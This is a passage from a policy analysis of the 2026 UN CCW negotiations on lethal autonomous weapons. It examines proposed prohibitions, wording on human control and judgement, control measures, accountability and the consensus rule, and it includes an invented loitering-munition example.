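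Without the paragraph, the draft prohibited certain uses but did not directly stop a government from stockpiling unlawful weapons or selling them. Legal reviews could prevent some of this, since a state that reviews a weapon during development may find that it can never use it, but they would do less to prevent exports. Armenia told the group it would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk of weapons being diverted to other users. India had also raised the risk of diversion.

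### Is existing law enough?

The remaining prohibitions mostly restate existing law, so they fit Russia's position that no further restrictions are necessary. Türkiye could also accept them, because its condition was that the text create no new obligations. The United States had the narrower concern that the text should state legal principles accurately and make clear which paragraphs went beyond them.

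Restating the law can still be useful because it shows engineers and commanders which of the many rules of IHL matter for this technology, and makes it harder for a government to claim that a rule does not apply. But it cannot settle how much uncertainty about a weapon's effects is acceptable, because states that agree on the general rule may apply it differently. Austria warned in September that many differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

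The ICRC considered the July draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for starting negotiations and urged states to preserve it. But it also argued that any binding instrument would need prohibitions and restrictions beyond those in existing IHL. Its working paper proposed two, so that the text would "not merely restate" the law. One concerned weapons that target people, and the other would have restored a limit on the kinds of objects that LAWS may attack.

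### Weapons that target people

The text does not specifically ban LAWS that attack people. Under the general rules, an army may aim them at enemy soldiers but not at civilians.

The ICRC proposed a new paragraph, 35 bis, that would have prohibited the development and use, in all circumstances, of LAWS designed or used so as to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The prohibition also covered any LAWS whose target profile, the pattern of sensor data that a weapon is set to attack, "otherwise represents one or more persons". The first quoted phrase closely follows the legal definition of an anti-personnel mine. The proposal would have prohibited a sentry gun that fires at any human shape, but not a munition that searches for tanks, because the munition's target profile represents the tank, even though the attack would kill the crew.

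The main reason is that the law protects soldiers from the moment they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and often only a person watching can tell that this has happened. A wounded man lying next to his rifle may look much like a sniper on a sensor. The ICRC adds that a weapon unable to recognise surrender could lead to violations of the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting so as to leave no survivors. It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of breaking the law.

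The ICRC also worries about the weapons' use outside war. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them. This is why the proposed ban covers development as well as use, unlike the prohibitions remaining in the draft. The campaign group Article 36 (2025) had named anti-personnel systems as one of two major gaps in an earlier version of the text, and warned that biases in a system's design could lead it to discriminate against particular people. The later drafts partly address this concern by recommending measures against unintended bias, but those measures rest on the assumption that systems that target people will remain in use.

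The objections from states such as Russia and Türkiye apply to any new rule, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be new. Existing law allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers and does not generally forbid using an autonomous weapon to do it. If a weapon cannot respect a surrender, using it may already be unlawful, so on this view a ban would add something only for weapons that can. And if Russia's claim that LAWS can reduce the harm done in war holds for weapons that target people, banning them could lead to more deaths.

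The case for a total ban therefore depends largely on how common the lawful cases are. A gun covering a sealed strip of ground that no civilian can enter is perhaps the best candidate, but even there an enemy soldier might try to surrender. If such cases are rare, a simple ban would rule out few lawful uses and would be easier to apply than a fresh judgement before every attack. It would also prevent governments from judging their own weapons too generously. If weapons could very reliably recognise surrender and injury, the legal argument for a total ban would weaken, though the concerns about policing and proliferation would remain.

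### Military targets that stop being military

The December text also listed restricting the use of LAWS to "military objects" among the measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. The July draft no longer includes this restriction.

The usual term in IHL is "military objectives", not "military objects". An object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is one by nature, a mountain pass may become one because of its location, and a school may become one because soldiers are using it as a barracks. The ICRC treats the December wording as a restriction to military objectives by nature, although a government could have argued that it covered all four kinds. Read literally, the word "objects" might have ruled out attacks on people, so the deletion may also have removed a partial version of the anti-personnel ban.

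The ICRC wanted to add a clearer version to the list of measures: "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature." Its example is a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops, which is a military objective by use while the soldiers are on board. If the bus goes back to carrying civilians, it is protected again, but a munition launched an hour earlier may still attack it. A warship or a missile is a military objective by nature and is much less likely to become a civilian object between launch and strike. The ICRC claims only that the risk is significantly lower, which is fair because some risk remains, for example if a tank's crew surrenders after launch.

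In September, the ICRC asked the group to restore the restriction limiting targets to military objectives by nature. It argued that all the measures on the list were necessary for autonomous weapons, even if the details varied. According to the United Nations transcript, Canada then said that the measures should depend on the context and that it did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. The restriction is stricter than existing law, which permits an attack on a bus while it is carrying troops, if the attack meets the other rules.

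The restriction may constrain armies less than it first appears, because it would apply only to LAWS. Under the final report's description, a weapon is not a LAWS if the people carrying out the attack have determined the specific target. An air force could still send a guided missile against a particular bridge or a particular school used as a barracks, but it could not send a munition to search for any building or vehicle that seemed to be in military use. This limit would matter most against forces that travel in ordinary vans and pickup trucks, which are also the vehicles a machine is most likely to confuse with civilian ones.

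## What the text requires of the people who use these weapons

Armies may still use any LAWS that the prohibitions do not cover. For those weapons, the text relies on people to keep each attack within the law, but delegates struggled to agree on what that involves. On the evening of 1 September 2026, when they had three days left, in den Bosch told them that on the human role "we are not in a very comfortable position", according to a United Nations transcript.

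The drafts use two words for this role, judgement and control. A commander who decides that a munition must stay away from a village is exercising judgement. The boundary that someone then programs into the munition is a form of control.

### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

Many governments had wanted a stronger phrase than "human judgement and control". Belgium told the group that this wording was already a compromise, and that it and others had started from "meaningful human control". Supporters of "meaningful" wanted to rule out token control, such as when an officer has five seconds to approve each target on a screen and always approves.

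The United States opposed both phrases. *Human Responsibility Retained*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, reports that American delegates argued in both March 2025 and March 2026 that existing IHL requires no such standard and that adopting one could needlessly restrict legitimate capabilities. They proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The choice between "care" and "control" matters in practice because a commander can take every care with a weapon that nobody can redirect or recall.

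The December 2025 rolling text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recounts that in den Bosch asked delegations in 2025 whether people always had to exercise judgement and control while a weapon was selecting and engaging a target, or whether in some situations they could do so earlier and less directly. "Context-appropriate" was compatible with both answers, so it postponed the disagreement.

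The July 2026 draft was more open about how direct human control must be. Norway said it made clear that human judgement and control does not necessarily mean constant direct control. On 11 August the chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated suggestions that changed the phrase to "control and human judgement" and added that human beings exercise such control "directly or indirectly".

Israel welcomed the new word order because the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that someone had to control the weapon throughout its operation. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs, but that the judgement must remain human. Pakistan objected that if "human" describes only the judgement, a reader could conclude that a machine may control itself. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal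 Autonomous Weapons* (2026) also asked the group to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control". China preferred the old order too, although it wanted the provision to centre on control rather than judgement. Greece could accept the change because the next sentence said who exercised the control.

The next sentence was more contentious than the word order. It allowed people to exercise control indirectly "provided they determine", from the attack's anticipated effects, that the use will comply with the law. Norway and Pakistan feared that a single decision before launch would be enough under this wording, whatever happened afterwards. Norway pointed to Additional Protocol I, which requires constant care and therefore a fresh assessment when circumstances change. Israel had the opposite objection, that the sentence might require a human decision for every use, which it said IHL does not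 require.

Ireland proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to demand constant control, which nobody could exercise over an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which no operator can abort the attack. Norway took the proposal to mean only that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment. This seems the better reading. It would not require an officer to supervise a ship's gun second by second, but an army would have to prepare for changes during a search lasting several hours.

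The ICRC took a similar middle position. It said that IHL requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to have direct control over the weapon.

The final report uses the phrase "control and human judgement". According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the parties the following week that the report treats both as a requirement and specifies how people exercise them. Hours before the adoption, a United Nations transcript shows, Türkiye had put on record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase. Norway could agree with the second point. The first conflicts with what supporters of the word "meaningful" had hoped for, because that word would have set a standard for the quality of control. But without further rules, nobody could have measured a weapon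 against that standard either. The list of control measures sets out the human role in practice.

### The control measures

The December text listed five measures through which states "should" ensure control, and the July draft listed four. Delegations disagreed about whether an army had to take all of them. The ICRC thought it did, while Israel, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, regarded them as practical tools to be used where appropriate. Pakistan was willing to leave the text ambiguous, saying, "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either."

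Although the United States opposed "human control", it considered three measures always necessary under the rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. How thoroughly an army carried them out would depend partly on what was feasible. By contrast, switching a weapon off or intervening in its operation might sometimes not be feasible.

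The final report seems to have kept the responsible chain of command, which ensures that identifiable people give the orders and answer for them. In December the same measure also covered a human assessment of legal obligations and "due regard for ethical considerations". Israel found this confusing and wanted only the first part. China thought "responsible" too subjective but was prepared to accept it. In another United Nations transcript, in den Bosch described splitting a measure in the draft of 3 September, with one part in its own sub-paragraph and the rest in the next. His description fits this measure.

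The limits on an operation changed more. The December text said that those responsible for using LAWS should be able to anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. Later wording said that they "can" limit the effects, which the United States found too weak because the law requires people to do so where necessary. China wanted to keep only the limit on types of targets, arguing that armies can meet the legal principles in different ways.

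In August, in den Bosch removed the number of engagements from the text. Denmark welcomed this, but the ICRC, Ireland, Nigeria, Norway and Portugal asked for it back. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number but still wanted it in the text, arguing that requiring a new authorisation after a certain number of attacks is a very practical way to keep a weapon within its commander's intentions. The number probably stayed out. In den Bosch said on 3 September that one measure, apparently this one, was essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, which mentioned targets, duration and scope. The December measure on military objects, which was dropped before July, had also confined LAWS to a defined perimeter. The reference to geographical scope partly replaces that limit.

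The next measure concerns changes that a weapon makes to its own mission. In April 2026, the measure was to ensure that the system could not "significantly" modify its mission parameters, according to the chair's summary quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). By August, it excluded "substantial" changes unless a human made or authorised them. Belgium worried that "a human" could be a manufacturer's employee approving a change the weapon had proposed, and asked for "a human operating the system". China and Israel thought the measure too strict, since people might authorise certain changes in advance.

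In den Bosch kept this measure but replaced "substantially" with "material", a term the United Kingdom said was familiar in legal reviews. Türkiye recorded its understanding that weapons could still perform autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters a person had already authorised. A munition could therefore fly around a storm without further approval. It is less clear whether the munition could follow a target a kilometre beyond its search area.

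Finally, operators need to be able to switch a weapon off. The August wording said they could deactivate or neutralise LAWS "in a timely manner". The United States objected that IHL sets no abstract time limits. It preferred wording based on the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which an army would neutralise a weapon, as far as feasible, once it no longer served its military purpose. It also suggested a separate measure on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement. China noted that some small weapons deactivate themselves when they lose contact. In den Bosch announced no deletion of the deactivation measure on 3 September, so the final report probably kept it in some form.

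Switzerland thought the practical measures had been "reduced considerably, perhaps already too much" during the talks, but could accept what remained.

### Legal review, testing and training

Before an army adopts a weapon, a legal review examines whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Under the December text, states "should" conduct such reviews. By 4 September, Türkiye counted this paragraph among those that use "must", which would make it one of the few provisions whose wording became stronger. But in den Bosch had also amended the paragraph on 3 September to address the concern that states have different legal obligations.

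Ukraine thought this concern was exaggerated. According to a United Nations transcript of the 2 September debate, it said that some states outside Additional Protocol I have effective review procedures, while some parties to the protocol have none. It also wanted a separate provision on modified weapons. An update that enables a munition to recognise vehicles under camouflage nets may require a new review even though the munition looks the same. The December text applied the review requirement to modifications with a "significant" impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The United Kingdom again proposed replacing "significant" with "material", which in den Bosch said he was now using throughout.

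Reviewers need to know how the weapon behaves, so testing comes next. The December text called for realistic simulations of use in operational environments, and the ICRC described the July draft as covering "realistic and variable" simulations. Australia then asked the group to restore the word "realistic", which the August suggestions had apparently omitted. Mexico wanted tests to reproduce the unpredictability of combat. The United Kingdom argued that simulations are not always necessary, because an army may be able to establish a weapon's performance by other means. A trial on a firing range is a reasonable alternative, but it rarely includes smoke, refugees or an enemy trying to deceive the sensors.

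The July draft also added four qualities that did not appear in December:

- **Predictable** means that users can tell in advance what the weapon will do.
- **Reliable** means that it does this consistently.
- **Explainable** means that people can understand why it produced a particular result.
- **Traceable**, as the United Kingdom explained the technical usage, means that they can reconstruct the data and decision logic behind the result.

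The United Kingdom said that predictability, explainability and traceability had no distinct legal meaning, and suggested dropping traceability because it largely overlaps with explainability. Australia, France and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently". In den Bosch kept the paragraph on 3 September because many delegations valued it, and added an explanation of what the terms required. He also reworded the paragraph so that states are asked to ensure that the weapon *can* be understood, because nobody can ensure that a person understands it.

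The December text called for guidance, training and instructions for operators and everyone in the responsible chain of command, and for interfaces that people can understand. The United Kingdom wanted to emphasise those who operate the weapons. The commanders above them need training just as much, because they choose where and for how long a weapon is used, often without seeing its screen.

The drafts deal separately with bias in data and automation bias. Bias in data can make software wrong about particular people or places. For instance, software trained mostly on images of modern lorries may misread an old one with wooden sides. JURIST gives the example of a system that identifies someone as a combatant partly because of skin colour. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. For example, an officer who has watched a system get 200 targets right may not check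 the next one.

For both, the December text said states should prevent and mitigate bias "as much as possible". Peru preferred "to the extent feasible" for bias in data. Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should", because it sees preventing and mitigating bias as part of the existing duty to take precautions. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on bias in the draft of 3 September, which suggests that in den Bosch had kept at least some of them.

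These measures apply before deployment and, where relevant, throughout a weapon's life. In December the text introduced them with the words "in addition to their legal obligations", which made clear that the measures were not legal obligations themselves. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the group to delete those words because the coalition wanted the text to become a binding instrument.

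### Investigation and accountability

The December text said that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about LAWS, since "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". In den Bosch told the parties that the final report also contains measures on responsibility and accountability. Few delegations dispute the principle, but it is harder to identify the person responsible.

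Some states want new rules partly because, as in den Bosch said, they see accountability gaps in IHL (Al-Monitor, 2026). Suppose a munition hits an ambulance. The commander relied on the test results, the testers followed the specification, and the programmer never knew where the army would use the weapon. Sri Lanka pointed out that liability for war crimes depends on what a person intended and knew, which makes it very difficult to convict a commander for a software failure. The state may still be responsible under international law, but that does not identify an individual for a court to try.

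Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This may be too strong, since a court could convict someone for launching a weapon they knew nobody could control. But control makes the evidence clearer. If one officer set the area and another approved an extension, investigators know whose decisions to examine.

Under the December text, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents, report them and take appropriate action where a violation may have occurred. Ukraine held that states had a customary duty to suppress and investigate violations, and that this was not exclusively an internal matter. Mozambique wanted each state to decide how to set up its mechanisms. In den Bosch shortened the provision on 3 September to what he called the essence, without "interfering in internal matters".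 The draft therefore left armies to investigate themselves and gave other governments no right to see the results.

### An invented operation

The following invented example uses numbers to show what the text requires of a commander. The *Scenario Compendium Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, contains realistic cases for legal analysis. UNIDIR held four workshops on them during the last session, according to UNODA.

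A commander wants to destroy six truck-mounted air-defence radars somewhere in an area of 10 by 10 kilometres. The army has 20 loitering munitions, each with a camera and software that recognises this model of truck. They will search for two hours, but after eight attacks the remaining munitions must wait for a new authorisation. About 300 civilian trucks are also in the area.

The people and the weapon have much the same roles as in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, which describes a munition that searches for radar signals. People decide that hostile radars are military objectives, compile a library of their signatures and set the level of confidence required for a match. The munition gathers the information, assesses the match and selects the individual radar to attack.

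The table compares the commander's decisions with the wording that delegations discussed in September 2026.

| Subject | The commander's decision | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One model of radar truck, and the confidence required for a match | How high that confidence must be |
| Area | 10 by 10 kilometres | Any maximum size |
| Duration | Two hours | Any maximum time, or how often to check for civilians |
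| Attacks | Eight before a new authorisation | Any maximum number |
| Changes to the mission | No new type of target, larger area or longer search without approval | When a change becomes "material" |
| Stopping | A radio signal, and automatic shutdown after two hours | How quick "timely" is |

The commander needs the test results to judge whether these limits are strict enough. Suppose the software mistakes a civilian truck for a radar truck once in every 100 scans, and the munitions scan each truck four times in two hours. If the errors are independent, the software has about a 4 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁴) of mistaking any given truck at least once. Among 300 civilian trucks, it would mistake about 12, twice the number of radars, and the munitions could attack them.

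Limiting the search to one hour, with two looks at each truck, would reduce the expected number of mistaken trucks to about six. Halving the area would have a similar effect if the trucks are evenly spread. The cap of eight prevents the munitions from making all 12 mistakes before anyone reviews the results, though it does not make any single attack more accurate. Better software helps most. With one error in 10,000 looks, the expected number over two hours is 0.12, or about one mistaken truck in every eight operations. The errors would not be independent, because if the software misidentifies a truck once, it will probably do so again, so the commander would also need to know which trucks cause the mistakes.

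The first error rate would be very hard to reconcile with the duty to distinguish civilian objects from military ones. The last might be acceptable, depending on the value of the radars and who is in the trucks. The text requires a weapon whose effects people can anticipate, but it does not specify where between these rates the limit lies. The ICRC acknowledged in September that the measures contain no thresholds, such as a maximum area or time.

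The December text does not require the commander to keep a log, but investigators would need one. It would have to record the software version and its test results, the confidence setting, the estimate of civilian traffic, the limits on the operation and the reasons for them, and the name of whoever approved any change.

Now suppose the munitions take off at 14:00, and at 15:10 buses begin evacuating civilians through the area. The commander orders a stop. Twelve munitions are still in the air, and ten receive the signal. One is already in its final dive, past Finland's point of no return. Jamming has cut off the other, which will keep searching for another 50 minutes, until it shuts down automatically at 16:00.

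Whether the army has complied with the deactivation measure depends on the version of the text. The December text asked for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-deactivation, so a two-hour timer might be enough. Under the August wording, 50 minutes would be hard to call timely. The American wording might not require a shutdown, because the munition would still be serving its purpose of destroying radars. The separate American proposal on suspending or cancelling an engagement would cover the case, but only as far as feasible. A munition that shut down after two minutes without contact would solve much of the problem, but it would make enemy jamming more effective.

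### Who decides what control means

Another army could fight the same battle with a two-day search and no cap on attacks, and say the context justified it. Sri Lanka warned that armies could easily cite the operational context to lower the level of control, and wanted the core requirements to be mandatory. Bangladesh thought phrases such as "can limit" risked making safeguards optional. Russia, by contrast, wants each state to choose the forms and methods of control.

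Some of those who accepted the text did not think it precise enough. France reminded delegations that they were not writing a treaty and could refine the elements later. Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft in its current form or a stronger one, and said the remaining improvements could wait for negotiations.

Waiting to set numerical limits makes sense. A two-hour limit might be too strict for a weapon in the open sea and far too lenient for one over a city, and any single figure would soon be out of date. The United Arab Emirates was right to warn against using one model of control in all circumstances.

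But procedures do not vary in the same way, so an instrument could let each army choose its own time limit but still require it to set one before launch, record the reasons and name the person who can stop the attack. The ICRC said that the measures on the list already reflect how armies use existing weapons, including autonomous ones, so requiring armies to apply them should not be a great burden. Australia still could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and Israel wanted to call them examples.

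Those who reply that detail can come later also assume that later drafts will be more detailed. The last weeks in Geneva give little reason to expect this. Austria told the parties in September that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes to the text, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been deleted. The same delegations would take part in any negotiations within the CCW. Those that want to decide for themselves what control means would have no obvious reason to accept stricter wording in a binding text than in a non-binding one.

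## Why all 128 states had to agree

The expert group did not vote, so a government that wanted looser rules on human control could block agreement by withholding its consent, without persuading any other party to the CCW. By August 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), 66 of the 128 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, but this majority could not decide anything without the others' consent.

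### Where the requirement comes from

The 2023 mandate is the clearest source of the consensus rule. In it, the parties required consensus on the elements and also told the group to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties reproduced this decision in 2025. The quoted phrase also covers the agenda, the timetable and the procedural parts of the report.

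The parties also told the group to apply the rules of procedure of the Sixth Review Conference *mutatis mutandis*, meaning with whatever changes a different body needs. Those rules have long been vague about voting. In an earlier version, the CCW's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), the chapter on decision-making is a single sentence, Rule 34, under which the conference takes decisions "in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention". Article 8 does not mention consensus either. The blog Disarmament Insight (2011) called the arrangement somewhat circular and pointed out that the rules leave open whether a decision needs consensus, a simple majority or a larger one.

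Article 8 requires the parties to adopt amendments and new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, so the rule depends on how states adopted the convention in 1980. Elvira Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a policy brief from a Hamburg peace research institute, explains that they adopted it without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. In 1995 the UN Office of Legal Affairs advised that a procedure that arose this way set no rule for later conferences, and that the parties were free to choose another.

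When the parties adopted their rules in December 2001, the conference president read out a statement on Rule 34. The statement, recorded in the CCW's *Final Document* (2001), affirmed that the parties had proceeded "on the basis of consensus" and that "no decisions have been taken by vote". It described past practice but did not require the parties to continue it. Twenty years later, Rosert still considered consensus more a CCW tradition than an explicit requirement.

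Rosert thinks a majority could end the tradition, and cites Rule 18, which makes a majority of the participating states a quorum. This step looks weak, because a quorum is the number of states that must be present, not the number that must agree. Changing the rules takes "a decision of the Conference" under Rule 51, and that decision would itself fall under Rule 34. A bold president might rule that a majority was enough, but the outvoted states would probably refuse to recognise the result. The argument also concerns only the Review Conference. The expert group had no such room for interpretation, because its mandate contains the word "consensus".

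### How silence becomes agreement

Consensus is easier to reach than unanimity. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper by two officials of the UN disarmament office, defines consensus as the absence of a formal objection and counts a request for a vote as an objection. The chair presents a text, asks whether anyone wants to speak, and declares the text adopted if nobody objects. A delegation that stays silent has joined the consensus, even if its government dislikes much of the text.

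The parties can make some decisions without a meeting, through a "written silence procedure". They receive a proposal in writing and adopt it if none of them objects before a deadline. They appointed the group's chair for 2022 this way, and the chair of their own annual meeting in 2025.

States that are absent cannot object. Only 85 parties took part in the November 2025 meeting that set the dates of the group's last session, but the decision applied to all 128. Under the 2006 version of the rules, a conference of 128 parties would have a quorum with 43 present. In September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that "128 states have reached consensus", in a post quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). His figure was the number of states with a right to object, and their governments may not all have studied and approved the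 text.

One formal objection can block a decision, however many states support it. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected at the end of a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty that also required consensus. According to Ebo and Prizeman, delegations then debated whether such overwhelming support could still count as consensus, and the conference president ruled that it could not. The supporters had to take the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote.

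Some diplomats believe that a state should not use this power freely. In 2012 Germany's ambassador described consensus as the result of a "fair and honest effort" to find an outcome that reflects the prevailing view and that the remaining states can tolerate. Disarmament Insight (2012), which reported the speech, described an unwritten duty for an isolated state not to block consensus except in extreme cases. Such a duty mostly restrains states that already accept it. The speech was about the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body, which has not held substantive negotiations for more than 25 years.

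The group applied consensus to the text as a whole. The GGE on LAWS rolling text of December 2025 opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so agreement on each paragraph was only provisional. This understanding protects delegations that make concessions early. If someone had deleted the sub-paragraph that persuaded Norway to accept the word "identify", for instance, Norway could have withdrawn its concession. But it also leaves every sentence open to bargaining until the end, when the delegations that most want a result are under the most pressure.

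### What a delegation can do about a paragraph it dislikes

A state can block the report by objecting. This has no legal consequences, but the other governments will know who caused the failure, and the objecting state also loses the paragraphs it wanted. Warning of an objection is therefore often more useful than formally objecting. The delegations that could not accept "shall" in the paragraph on making and transferring weapons got the paragraph removed without blocking the report. A state may avoid blame entirely if another is willing to take it. Ebo and Prizeman observe that governments that share an objection can "hide behind" the delegation that voices it, which makes the opposition look smaller than it is.

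A state can also trade, as India tried to do over the word "lethal", but it has to give up something it values and offer something that others want. Every state has the same right to block the report, but that right is most useful to the states that least need an outcome. Austria could have blocked the report to save the paragraph on transfers, just as its opponents could block it to remove the paragraph. But Austria wanted a text to negotiate from, whereas a government that considers existing law sufficient loses little if the talks produce nothing.

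The easiest option for a state that objects to a paragraph is to let it pass and explain its position for the record, as Germany and Türkiye both did in September 2026. But the paragraph stays in the text. Diplomats treat wording adopted by consensus as "agreed language", which later negotiators can reuse without arguing about it again, and they are more likely to remember the paragraph than the state's explanation.

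A state with stronger objections can dissociate itself, which means letting the text pass while declaring that it is not bound by some or all of it. In July 2025, for example, the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs of a UN report on information security because it objected to references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. Russia went further over a UN framework on managing ammunition, declaring that it did not intend to comply with the provisions. The working group recorded that the group's report had been adopted "without a vote" instead of "by consensus".

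Dissociation saves the document but makes it somewhat less valuable. Ebo and Prizeman warn that it could encourage an "à la carte" approach, in which states choose the parts they like, and note that later negotiators are less likely to treat wording a state has dissociated from as agreed. The dissociating state also weakens its own position, since it can hardly complain when other governments disown the paragraphs it cares about.

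### The blockages of 2021 and 2022

The expert group had no agreed recommendations on LAWS to give the Sixth Review Conference. According to Digital Watch, its 2020 chair had listed some points that might attract consensus. One was that whoever operates or commands a weapon should have to judge the circumstances in which it is used, partly by placing limits on the weapon. Delegations were still negotiating something close to this in 2026, so the difficulty was mainly in getting states to agree to adopt existing ideas.

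The conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021, but the parties did not open negotiations. They gave the expert group ten more days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", without mentioning elements of an instrument. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that the consensus rule had allowed a few countries to block progress on both autonomous and incendiary weapons.

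The GGE on LAWS lost much of its first week in 2022 to procedure. According to its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the session opened on 7 March, but the group met only informally from 9 to 11 March. It adopted its agenda and confirmed its rules on 25 July, the first day of its second and last session. It discussed substance that day and the next, and worked on its report from 26 to 29 July.

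By then eleven states had submitted a draft of a sixth CCW protocol. The group's conclusions fill four paragraphs and list much the same options that states had put forward in 2018, without choosing among them. The group also recognised that a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts, and that the people who plan and carry out attacks must obey IHL. Both points were settled law long before anyone proposed a protocol on LAWS. The group's main recommendation was that it should continue and "intensify the consideration of proposals".

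The parties' annual meeting that November did little to speed up the talks. In *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, written for Reaching Critical Will, Acheson (2022) complained that Russia alone had overridden the priorities of nearly everyone else, and that the convention was "turning into a one-state forum". That phrase overstates the case, since the meeting did agree on dates for the following year's work. The group could also reach consensus on a more substantial report, as it did in 2023.

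### Objecting to the rules instead of the text

The group also needs consensus to confirm its rules of procedure at its opening meetings. A government can therefore delay the work without criticising the text.

In recent years the dispute has been about Chapter X of the rules, which covers observers. The 2006 version lets non-governmental organisations attend public meetings, submit written contributions, and speak if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that Russia would confirm the rules for the November 2024 annual meeting only if the parties restricted observers, and that the parties met informally as a result. Reaching Critical Will's account of the 2023 annual meeting also describes speeches "delivered in informal mode". The parties still took decisions at both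 meetings, including the 2023 mandate, so a dispute over the rules doesn't stop the CCW from making decisions, but it does let one state decide the terms on which the others meet.

Russia set a similar condition on 31 August 2026, as the expert group's last session opened. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia was ready to confirm the rules on the understanding that the group would apply Chapter X as it had at the previous session. Russia said that if non-governmental participants politicised the work or, worse, accused states of anything, the decision to confirm the rules would become "null and void" and the group would have to reconsider it. It added that this understanding applied only to this session and set no precedent.

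In den Bosch took note of the statement without accepting or rejecting the condition. Doing either would probably have started a debate. He said he wanted a substantial technical debate and would use his powers under the rules while upholding the rights of delegations. Nobody else asked for the floor, and he moved to the next item.

The condition gave Russia leverage, even if Russia sincerely objects to campaigners criticising governments in a meeting of experts. In den Bosch had just reminded delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours. If a campaigner had named Russia in a speech about drones, Russia could have had a reason to reopen the rules, which would have left less time for the text. When a group's mandate is about to expire, a long enough delay has the same result as a formal objection, and the state responsible doesn't have to explain what it dislikes about the text.

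Such disputes also discourage people from running the meetings. The parties had trouble finding someone to preside over the Seventh Review Conference, and Reaching Critical Will (2025) called this unsurprising, given how often states had used procedural arguments to prevent substantive debate.

### Is consensus worth the price?

The main argument for consensus is that it keeps the states that build these weapons in the talks. Ebo and Prizeman credit it with bringing militarily significant states into the CCW, and note that governments sceptical of new rules have joined the discussions on LAWS. If a majority could outvote them on every paragraph, some would probably stop coming. Rosert, who wants to change the rule, accepts that states are more likely to comply with norms they have agreed to, and that opponents who keep hearing the same arguments gradually adjust their positions. That effect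 would fade if the supporters of arms control met on their own.

The CCW's record gives this argument only modest support. Rosert counts one new ban on an inhumane weapon in the forty years after 1980, the protocol on blinding lasers. Rosert considers the protocol on unexploded munitions, adopted in 2003, fairly weak because it places the burden of clearance on the affected countries instead of the armies that left them there. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions had to do so outside the CCW. Patience has had more effect on LAWS, where the group went from four short paragraphs in 2022 to a detailed text in 2026. The group has shown less sign of movement on whether to make any of it binding.

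Consensus also gives a text weight. Russia and the United States cannot dismiss the 2026 elements as the work of their critics, because either could have blocked them. But only the language that survived the bargaining carries this weight, and each government that records its own interpretation reduces it slightly.

A government that disliked a CCW protocol on LAWS could stay out of it. Defenders of the consensus rule can argue that no state should have to accept limits on its weapons against its will, but states have that protection without the rule. The rule gives a government a say over what other states may agree among themselves. A government may have a reason to want that say, because a widely accepted protocol would create pressure on the states outside it and could influence how lawyers interpret existing law. This interest is real but weaker than the interest in not being bound.

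Several governments have objected to the consensus rule at CCW meetings. Austria said consensus should not be a pretext for refusing the interests of the majority, and Brazil, Chile and Mexico jointly said decisions should not be subject to a veto, according to the news site InDepthNews. Russia replied by calling its critics "very loud". Human Rights Watch (2022) concluded that the CCW had run its course.

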